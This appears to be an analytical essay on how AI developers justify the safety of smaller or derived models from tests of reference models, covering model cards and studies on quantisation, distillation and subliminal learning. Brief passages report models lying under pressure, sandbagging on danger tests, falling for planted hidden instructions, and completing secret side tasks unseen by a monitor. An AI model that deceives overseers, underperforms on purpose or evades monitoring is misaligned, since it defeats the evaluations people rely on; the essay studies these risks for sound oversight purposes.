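GPT-4.1 did very well on one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, but badly on the other, where it scored below o3 and GPT-4o mini. Customers deciding whether to switch could have used that information in April. The Hub's scores supported OpenAI's claim about ordinary safety tests, but they didn't include any dangerous-capability evaluations, so they didn't support its claim that GPT-4.1 was far from a capability threshold.

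OpenAI now usually covers small models in the flagship's documents, as it did for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families. Versions that differ only in thinking for longer may get a single sentence. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it sent readers to the existing o3 card because the two used the same underlying model. Practice still varies. The March 2026 release note for GPT-5.4 mini covers which users will get the model and links to a blog post, but does not mention safety testing.

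Two OpenAI updates show why a rule based on frontier status or capability isn't enough. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because the model had become overly agreeable. In June, it withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had wanted to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. Neither update made the model much more capable, so a company that looked only for large capability gains would have had no reason to run new safety tests on either.

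### Deep Think and the size of an improvement

Google's rule depends on what a model can do, so a company should find it harder to avoid by relabelling the model. Google released a test case on 12 February 2026, the updated Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark for abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and said these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, the public had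 used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

Google's first answer was weak whichever model Deep Think used. If Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, it was a later version of that model, and a score 2.7 times as high looks like a material increase in performance. If it ran on a new frontier model, the framework called for a risk assessment for that model's first external release.

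In Google's defence, the framework in force at the time allowed it to skip steps if an earlier assessment was "still appropriate". ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles, and success at them is only indirect evidence that a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Some of the difference may also come from Deep Think reasoning for longer than the standard model. But Google had already seen extra thinking time affect its safety findings with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so a jump of more than 50 points was a good reason to check again.

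In its second answer, Google said it had checked. If so, it may have done everything its framework required, since the framework called for an assessment but not for publication. Outsiders could not tell, because they could see the benchmark score but not the safety results. Under the April 2026 rule, Google could also concede that the improvement was material but argue that it did not weaken the case for accepting the risks. Readers would need at least a summary of the screening tests to judge that argument.

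### Grok Code Fast 1 and a model's purpose

xAI's rule looked the easiest to enforce, since it named a test, a number and a consequence. MASK measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone gives it a reason to lie. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%.

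xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something to this. People use a coding model mainly to write and change software, and a test built around lying under pressure may not reflect that work very well. OpenAI makes a similar point in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it writes that its conversational safety tests do not reflect the real-world risk of a coding-focused model.

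OpenAI published the conversational results anyway and added tests suited to the product, including one that measured whether the model avoided destroying a user's changes to files. OpenAI also ran biology and cybersecurity evaluations, and GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A coding model can thus pose less risk than a chatbot in some areas and more in others.

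Gallagher argues that honesty matters more for a model that acts on its own, because the risk of losing control of it is greater. A coding agent may work unsupervised for a long time and then report what it did. If it falsely reports that its code passed every test, a programmer may put faulty software into use. MASK might be a poor measure of that kind of lying, but in that case xAI needed a better one. A week earlier, it could have exempted coding models in the framework and named a substitute test. Because xAI made the exception only when a model failed, readers have little reason to trust the limit.

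xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in at 49%, one point under the limit. That satisfied the rule, but a one-point margin is thin reassurance about a model that lies in nearly half the cases on the test.

A model's purpose can also change after release. OpenAI built GPT-4.1 for software developers. Michelle Pokrass, who led its post-training research, wrote that the company initially planned to offer it only to them. Users asked for it in ChatGPT, and a month after launch OpenAI added it for paying subscribers and made GPT-4.1 mini the fallback for free users. A company that skips a test because a model is meant for programmers needs to run that test before offering the model to everyone else.

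## How a smaller model's report relies on tests of another model

A developer that decides not to run full tests on a new model still needs a reason to consider it safe. It usually cites its tests of a related model, called the reference model, and argues that the new one is no more dangerous. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company promised a detailed technical report once per model family. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston objected, fearing that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

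### The inference step by step

The developer starts from the finding that the reference model stayed below every capability threshold, and shows that the new model is no more capable than the reference model in any risk domain. The developer concludes that the new model is also below every threshold.

Developers usually have much more evidence about the reference model than about how another model compares with it. To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had experts try to extract information useful for weapons and compare it with what they could find on the web. It also studied how well the model persuaded 610 people, and ran each hacking challenge between 10 and 200 times. To compare a later model with Gemini 3 Pro, Google may rely on the quicker screening in its framework, which doesn't always include tests for dangerous capabilities.

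Both measurements contain errors, so the argument needs a margin. For each risk domain, let r be the reference model's measured level, g the new model's gain over it (negative if the new model is weaker), m the margin for error and T the capability threshold. The new model passes if

r + g + m < T

in every domain.

Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 100 in cyber and biology, with a threshold of 70 in each. The reference model scored 50 in cyber and 40 in biology. Its scores could be wrong by 6 points and the comparison by 8. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(6² + 8²), or 10 points. Here are two invented models, one that passes and one that fails:

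| New model | Domain | r | g | m | Total | Below 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cyber | 50 | +5 | 10 | 65 | Yes |
| A | Biology | 40 | −10 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| B | Cyber | 50 | +12 | 10 | 72 | No |
| B | Biology | 40 | −30 | 10 | 20 | Yes |

Model B is weaker than the reference model on average, and the best estimate of its cyber score is 62, below the threshold of 70. It still fails because the developer can't rule out a true score above 70. The developer therefore has to test model B directly in cyber, but failing doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

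Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks is a verbal description rather than a point on a scale. It describes how much a model would help an attacker with low or medium resources, and experts weigh several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has reached it. Google DeepMind applies a safety margin by adding mitigations when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. But it doesn't state the size of the margin, so outsiders can't put a number on it in the formula.

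The model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes alert thresholds as part of a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the capability threshold. In the invented example, an alert threshold of 45 would leave 25 points for improvement and error. The reference model scored 50 in cyber, which uses up five of those points, so the developer should check the model's successors more carefully in that area.

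The inference from a flagship model to a smaller one is about dangerous abilities. Whether safeguards also carry over is a separate question that needs experiments, because a small model can have less knowledge of viruses than the flagship and still be easier to prompt into revealing it.

### From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google's Gemini 3 cards show how the argument changed over nine months. The dates below come from Google DeepMind's index of model cards, and the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash is the day the model launched.

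| Model | Card dated | Reference model | Google's comparison | Extra tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 3 Pro | Less capable | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Less capable | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material increase in the risk domains | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material increase in the risk domains | Cyber |
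| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material increase in the risk domains | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | None; Google tested it in full | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | No material increase in the risk domains | None |

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than 3 Pro and that the company could therefore rely on 3 Pro's results. But Google had run its full CBRN tests on a "similar earlier version" of 3 Pro. It judged that the final version had not changed materially and ran only limited further tests on it. Flash's CBRN assessment therefore depends on comparing Flash with the final 3 Pro, and the final 3 Pro with the earlier version.

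Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the easiest case to accept. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), it scored 16.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 44.4% for 3.1 Pro. It also did worse on every other benchmark for which the two models' cards give comparable scores.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind replaced "less capable" with the claim that the model had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in frontier safety compared with 3.1 Pro. In the formula, g no longer has to be zero or less, only smaller than what Google considers material.

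The new wording fits Google's recent releases. TNW's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026) reports that Google released three Flash models in six weeks but had not updated its Pro line since early 2026. With each release, Google had less basis for calling the new Flash model weaker than its months-old flagship.

Google also ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold in that domain, which is sensible when the buffer is partly gone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) includes no such tests, although it relies on the same reference model, 3.1 Pro. Flash-Lite's scores make the omission easier to defend. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding through a command line, it scored 54.0% to 3.1 Pro's 73.8%. But it matched 3.1 Pro's 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, another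 coding test, and beat 3.1 Pro on a benchmark of office work. Flash-Lite's benchmark table leaves out 3.1 Pro, so readers have to find those figures in another model's card.

### Gemini 3.6 Flash and its benchmark scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) does include 3.1 Pro in its table, and the scores sit awkwardly with the safety assessment a few paragraphs later. Here are five of the ten results:

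| Benchmark | Task | 3.6 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 63.9% | 42.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software projects | 49% | 12% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Using a computer | 83.0% | 76.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Varied coding tasks | 58.7% | 54.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding through a command line | 78.0% | 73.8% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash is ahead on all ten. But Google wrote in the same card that 3.1 Pro was its most generally capable model at the time, and that 3.6 Flash did not perform materially better in the framework's risk domains.

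Machine-learning research is one of those domains. Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, advertises a "significant improvement in ML Research" over 3.5 Flash, citing a rise on MLE-Bench from 49.7% to 63.9%. The gap between 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro is even larger.

Even so, Google could be right on both counts, because neither MLE-Bench nor DeepSWE tests whether a model has reached a threshold. A model reaches Google's threshold for automating research when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A model could get much better at engineering exercises and still be far from that threshold.

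Google measures progress towards that threshold with RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take human engineers several hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think averaged 1.27 on a scale where 1 matches a human-written solution, and was still below the alert threshold. A score of about 1.27 or less for 3.6 Flash would largely reconcile the MLE-Bench result with Google's assessment, but the card doesn't include one.

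Deep Think, a longer-reasoning mode, may also account for some of the difference. Google used it for most of its danger tests on 3.1 Pro, but the benchmark table lists plain "Gemini 3.1 Pro", so the model tested for danger may have been stronger than the one in the table. Deep Think can't explain the cyber result, since Google found that it gave no advantage there.

Another possible cause is the software that lets a model use tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) describes running SWE-Bench Pro five times with an internal version of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and averaging the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same score on that test in February and July, so Google probably reused the February figure. A change of setup might explain a few points, but it would need to have a very large effect to explain a rise from 12% to 49%.

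DeepSWE is probably most relevant to cybersecurity, because a model that can finish long software projects may also get further through a multi-stage cyberattack. Google did test 3.6 Flash again in that domain and found it below the capability threshold, but didn't publish a score.

The CBRN claim is the hardest to check because the table has no benchmark of scientific knowledge, although 3.1 Pro's card includes two. Google could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing one row per risk domain with both models' scores on the same dangerous-capability test.

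### What Google found when it tested a Flash model

Google ran the full assessment on the next model, 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), dated 23 days after the 3.6 Flash card, reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for cyber and CBRN but no capability threshold. In February, 3.1 Pro had stayed below the CBRN alert threshold.

Some experts who tested 3.7 Flash got accurate, usable information about every stage of the harm in both CBRN scenarios they tried. Google still placed the model below the capability threshold because average scores were modest and the experts had to explicitly steer it to get some details. The model was also better than 3.1 Pro at situational awareness, which includes recognizing that it is being tested, but it could not get around the test's restrictions.

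These results support Google's conclusion about 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash builds on 3.6 Flash and beats it on nearly every benchmark in the card, so if 3.7 Flash was below the capability thresholds, 3.6 Flash almost certainly was too.

They give less support to Google's claim that 3.6 Flash was no material advance on 3.1 Pro. The CBRN gain may have come mostly with 3.7 Flash, which scored 82.1% on LABBench2, a biology benchmark, compared with 76.1% for 3.6 Flash. It may also have built up over several Flash models while Google was relying on 3.1 Pro's results. Or Google's standards may have changed, since it revised its framework in April. Google had recalibrated its CBRN assessment once before, after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and the newer 3 Pro then did not reach it. The cards don't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

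For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google returned to inferring risk from another model's tests, with 3.7 Flash as the reference model. This was a better reference than 3.1 Pro had been for 3.6 Flash, because 3.7 Flash was the immediate predecessor and Google had tested it only weeks earlier. But the buffer was partly gone in two domains, cyber and CBRN. With 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, Google had treated an earlier model's cyber alert as a reason for extra cyber tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no extra tests in either domain. It refers to "our assessments", which may include quick versions of the danger tests, but gives only the conclusion.

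The inference is weakest for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, released on the same day. According to TNW, Google tuned it to find and fix software vulnerabilities and offers it only to trusted testers and governments. Since Google tuned the model for a skill that attackers also use, it can't assume g is small in cyber. Google DeepMind's index has no separate entry for this model or its predecessor, 3.5 Flash Cyber. Under its framework, Google DeepMind can skip a full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance staff accept the remaining risk. OpenAI, by comparison, published a system card for GPT-6 Cyber.

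Google's next flagship has its own full report. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) covers CBRN, cyber, manipulation and loss of control, and has a section on whether the model recognises CBRN tests and deliberately does badly on them. This matters more when other models depend on the results. If a reference model deliberately did badly, the developer could underestimate its abilities and repeat the mistake for every model compared with it.

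### Content safety and training data

Google runs automated tests for everyday harms such as hate speech on each new model, rather than relying on a reference model. It publishes only the change from an earlier model. The figures below are in percentage points, and a fall is an improvement in every column.

| Model | Compared with | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
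| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

Adding up the text column doesn't show how often 3.8 Flash breaks the rules compared with 2.5 Flash, because Google revises the tests between cards and warns that results in different cards are not directly comparable.

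Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 10% of the prompts in a test, and its successor B to 5%, a change of −5 percentage points. The developer then writes a harder test, on which B gives unsafe answers to 12% of the prompts and the next model, C, to 9%, a change of −3 points. Adding the changes gives −8 points, which suggests that C's rate is 2%, but nobody has run C on the first test, and its rate on the harder one is 9%.

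The comparison model also varies. Google compares each Flash model with an earlier Flash, each Flash-Lite with an earlier Flash-Lite, and 3.1 Pro with 3 Pro, so the family has no common baseline. Within one card, Google compares 3.6 Flash with 3.5 Flash for content safety and with 3.1 Pro for severe risks. For the tone score in the 3.8 Flash card, the column heading lists 3.7 Flash as the comparison model, but the footnote lists Gemini 3 Flash.

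Google also doesn't publish the starting rates. The multilingual result for 3.8 Flash got worse by 5.4 points, which Google calls a slight regression. That change would nearly quadruple a starting rate of 2% but raise a rate of 30% by less than a fifth. Google adds that staff reviewed the flagged answers and found the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. That is reassuring, but a customer who works in Hindi or Portuguese still can't learn from it how often the model fails.

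A reader has to open six cards to find out what Google trained 3.8 Flash on. The 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card, which refers them to 3.6 Flash, then 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash and finally 3 Pro. Only the last, Google DeepMind's card for 3 Pro, describes the data, as a mixture of web documents, code, images, audio, video, licensed material, user data and AI-generated text.

Even that description can't be complete for 3.8 Flash. Google published it in November 2025 for a model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, while the cutoff for 3.8 Flash is as late as March 2026 on some subjects. The broad categories may still apply, but none of the six cards describes the newer material Google must have added. The arrangement is simpler for Gemma 4, Google's family of downloadable models, because one document, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026),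 covers the whole family.

### Addenda, shared cards and separate cards

OpenAI usually covers smaller or updated models in an addendum or a shared family card, so readers have fewer documents to open than with Google's chain. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, they have two to open, the appendix and the Astra card.

OpenAI used the same kind of inference as Google when it skipped the highest-level biology tests for Luna, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference model. But OpenAI measured g in the risk domain itself, using lower-level biology tests, and named the result it relied on. Readers can check this much more easily than a statement that a model shows no material increase.

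A developer can also reach different conclusions about two models that share a card. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 covers biological risks in detail, including expert red-teaming, virology tasks and trials of how much a model helps people trying to acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. It released Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2 standard.

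Anthropic could not have reached that verdict on Sonnet 4 from Opus 4's results alone. A flagship's results show that a weaker model is below a threshold only if the flagship is below it too. If the flagship may have crossed it, the developer has to test the smaller model, give it the flagship's safeguards, or find a less capable reference model that stayed below the threshold, as OpenAI did when it compared Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

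Some small models have their own cards. Anthropic published a separate system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, its small model, in October 2025. A month earlier, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a cheaper model with reasoning "near the level of Grok 4". xAI tested this cheaper model for several safety-related behaviours before release. A separate card may still give little detail, but customers can see which results belong to the model they are using.

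## Whether tests of one model predict the safety of another in its family

Developers often have good evidence that a smaller model is less able to do harm than their flagship, at least for a while. They have less reason to assume that it refuses the same requests and resists the same tricks, because a small change to a model can alter its behavior while barely affecting its capabilities.

### How long a small model stays behind

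Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5.5, released eight months later, scored 158.2. The index also shows small models reaching, or nearly reaching, the level of flagships less than a year older:

| Small model | Score | Earlier flagship | Score | Months between releases |
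|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.1 | Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 156.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 148.7 | o3 | 147.3 | 11 |

Epoch's uncertainty ranges overlap in all four pairs. A flagship also tends to score higher than the small models of its own generation. GPT-5.4 scored 156.1, well above GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller nano (146.2). But Gemini 3.5 Flash came within 0.3 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three-month-old model whose tests Google used as evidence that Flash was safe.

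In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that downloadable models in general lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't study in advance.

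General benchmarks reveal little about particular dangers, so measurements of hacking ability are more useful here. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made such measurements in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares downloadable models with closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. These models are large but can be cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

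Better training methods help models trained with less compute catch up. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, they could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations two years later, so a model's small size or low price is not a reliable sign that it is harmless.

A comparison with last year's flagship can therefore become outdated. If testers found one small model weaker than a flagship, that finding still holds for those two models, but the next small model may be stronger than the same flagship. The developer then needs a newer reference model, which may have crossed a capability threshold that the old one had not. The old test results can also become outdated because users with better tools may get more out of a model than testers did at launch.

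In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4, then its largest model, needed stricter safeguards. In October 2026, 17 months after Opus 4 came out, the company released a small model, Haiku 5.5. It treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1 (Anthropic, 2026).

Even an up-to-date overall score doesn't reliably show how dangerous a model is in a specific area. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.9 on Anthropic's capability index, close to Opus 5.5's 169.1, yet Anthropic judged it much less capable than Opus 5.5 at developing new chemical or biological weapons and gave it narrower safeguards. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Opus 5 on most tests, but it beat both Opus 5 and the still more capable Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA sequences. A developer that looked only at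 the overall ranking would have had no reason to check for this. Haiku 5.5 then struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, so the result probably adds little danger.

### Small and large models on the same safety tests

Anthropic also publishes some of the best comparisons of how models in the same family behave. Its lines, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. A dash marks a figure that Anthropic's summaries don't give.

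| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| Refused harmful computer tasks | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Fell for hidden instructions within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | – | 1.0% | – |
| Completed a secret side task unnoticed | – | 6% | – | 49% | – |

Haiku 5.5 did slightly better than Opus 5.5 on refusals. The coding test had only 61 harmful requests, each run ten times, so a three-point gap amounts to about two requests and may be chance. The gap between the two Haiku generations is much larger than any gap between the newer models, so a model's generation predicted refusals better than its size did.

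Hidden instructions, however, worked seven times as often on Haiku 5.5 as on Opus 5.5. In these attacks, someone plants text in a web page or email that tells the model to work against its user. The attacks almost never worked on Haiku 5.5 in coding (0.2%) but often did when it operated a computer through its screen (24.4%). Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as built for browser use, among other things, so some customers will use it for the kind of work in which it is most vulnerable to these attacks.

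The last test measured whether a model could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor noticing. Anthropic hid the model's written reasoning from the monitor. Haiku scored low partly because of limited skill, as the monitor caught most of its attempts, and partly because it often declined to try. Predicting Haiku's result from Opus's would have been far too pessimistic.

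Honesty doesn't follow a simple order either. Under pressure from users or instructions to say something false, Sonnet 5.5 stuck to its beliefs more often than Opus 5.5 but less often than the older Sonnet 5. But Anthropic reported in one system card that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models, and rated its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnets, although the model did not advance the company's capability frontier.

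At OpenAI, too, GPT-4o mini resisted one set of jailbreaks better than the more capable GPT-4.1. All these models went through their own safety training, which can compensate for smaller size. The experiments below isolate individual steps in making a sibling model, usually without any attempt to repair its safety afterwards.

### Quantised copies

A quantised copy of a model differs from the original only in the rounding of its numbers, so it is about as close a relative as a model can have. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of a model and a number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of these, the quality of the model's writing held steady or improved while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

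The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B, compressed with a popular 4-bit method called GPTQ. Its refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. Seven of the 11 copies made with GPTQ or a similar method, AWQ, were in this group of nine. A company that checked only writing quality could have approved all nine. Milder formats, with roughly five to eight bits per weight, changed refusals by less than three points in every model, according to the AI grader. A second AI grader relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them, and all the dangerous combinations still counted as dangerous under its labels.

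Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, examined why the effects vary so much. Kaya compared three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, with their quantised copies on the same prompts, and registered the main tests in advance.

The 8-bit copies got different verdicts from their originals on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. A single prompt that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore weak evidence that the copy is less safe, and a tester has to compare rates over many prompts.

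At 4 bits the three models went different ways:

- Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a test that makes refusal harder. Out of 562 harmful requests, 68 changed from a safe answer to a harmful one and 33 changed back, a net rise of 35, or 6.2 percentage points. Kaya's own labels on a sample put the rise at 19 points, with a wide range of 6 to 33.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had become more reluctant in general.
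- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, keeping their overall size the same. The effects of these shuffled versions averaged close to zero, so the shifts depended on the specific pattern of errors. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, caused no shift in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.

Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell 21 to 23 points when it was quantized with GPTQ and AWQ, while Kaya's default 4-bit copy of the same model complied less often. The comparison is loose because the prompts differed, but it is a good reason not to rely on tests of one 4-bit copy to judge another. Neither study covers pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights. Pruning, like quantization, changes the weights, so a developer should not assume that a pruned model will refuse as often as the original.

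### Distillation and further training

A student model might copy its teacher's caution as well as its knowledge during distillation. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same family, across three families. The students already had safety training, and the new training data was harmless. They presented the data either as plain text or in the chat format the models normally use. They also fine-tuned the students on the same data without a teacher.

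The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, using the test on which distillation did the most damage in each family.

| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned without teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
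| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Scores on other tests changed less. Llama's rate on SORRY-Bench, for example, rose only from 26.7% to 30.9%. For Qwen, distillation in plain text did almost no damage. The distilled model's safety therefore depended heavily on a formatting choice that customers would never see.

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher weakened refusals as much as distillation did, so much of the loss may come from further training on data that contains no refusals. Developers usually add safety training after such a step, so these figures don't describe finished products. Still, a developer can't assume that a small model has kept its refusals just because its teacher and data were harmless.

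Distilling a model's refusals may not pass on its safety. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), student models trained on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini became easier to jailbreak, although jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that the students magnified the teacher's small flaws. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of reducing bias on four datasets and found that distillation did not reliably preserve their benefits. It preserved them best when teacher and student were similar in size, so a flagship's bias reduction may carry over less well to a much smaller model distilled from it.

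Fine-tuning a model for one field can also change its behavior in unrelated fields. In earlier experiments, models trained only to write insecure code endorsed extremist politics. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful answers from a single combination of subject and task, such as medical tutoring. They then tested the models on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects.

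The bad behaviour spread widely, and more easily across subjects than across tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance too, but less likely to write harmful critiques. A developer that tests a medical version only on medical questions could therefore miss most of the problem. Training these models on good answers from almost any one combination of subject and task then brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero.

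### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

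Shared origins help explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d to those weights. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output moves when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

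ηJᵀJd,

where η is a small positive step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so to this approximation, imitating the teacher on any subject either moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change or leaves it where it was. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

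Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the shared start matters. They trained small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. These are their results for a family of models called Pythia, with a comparison to OLMo models in the last row:

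| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

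Traits can pass between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar contrast in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

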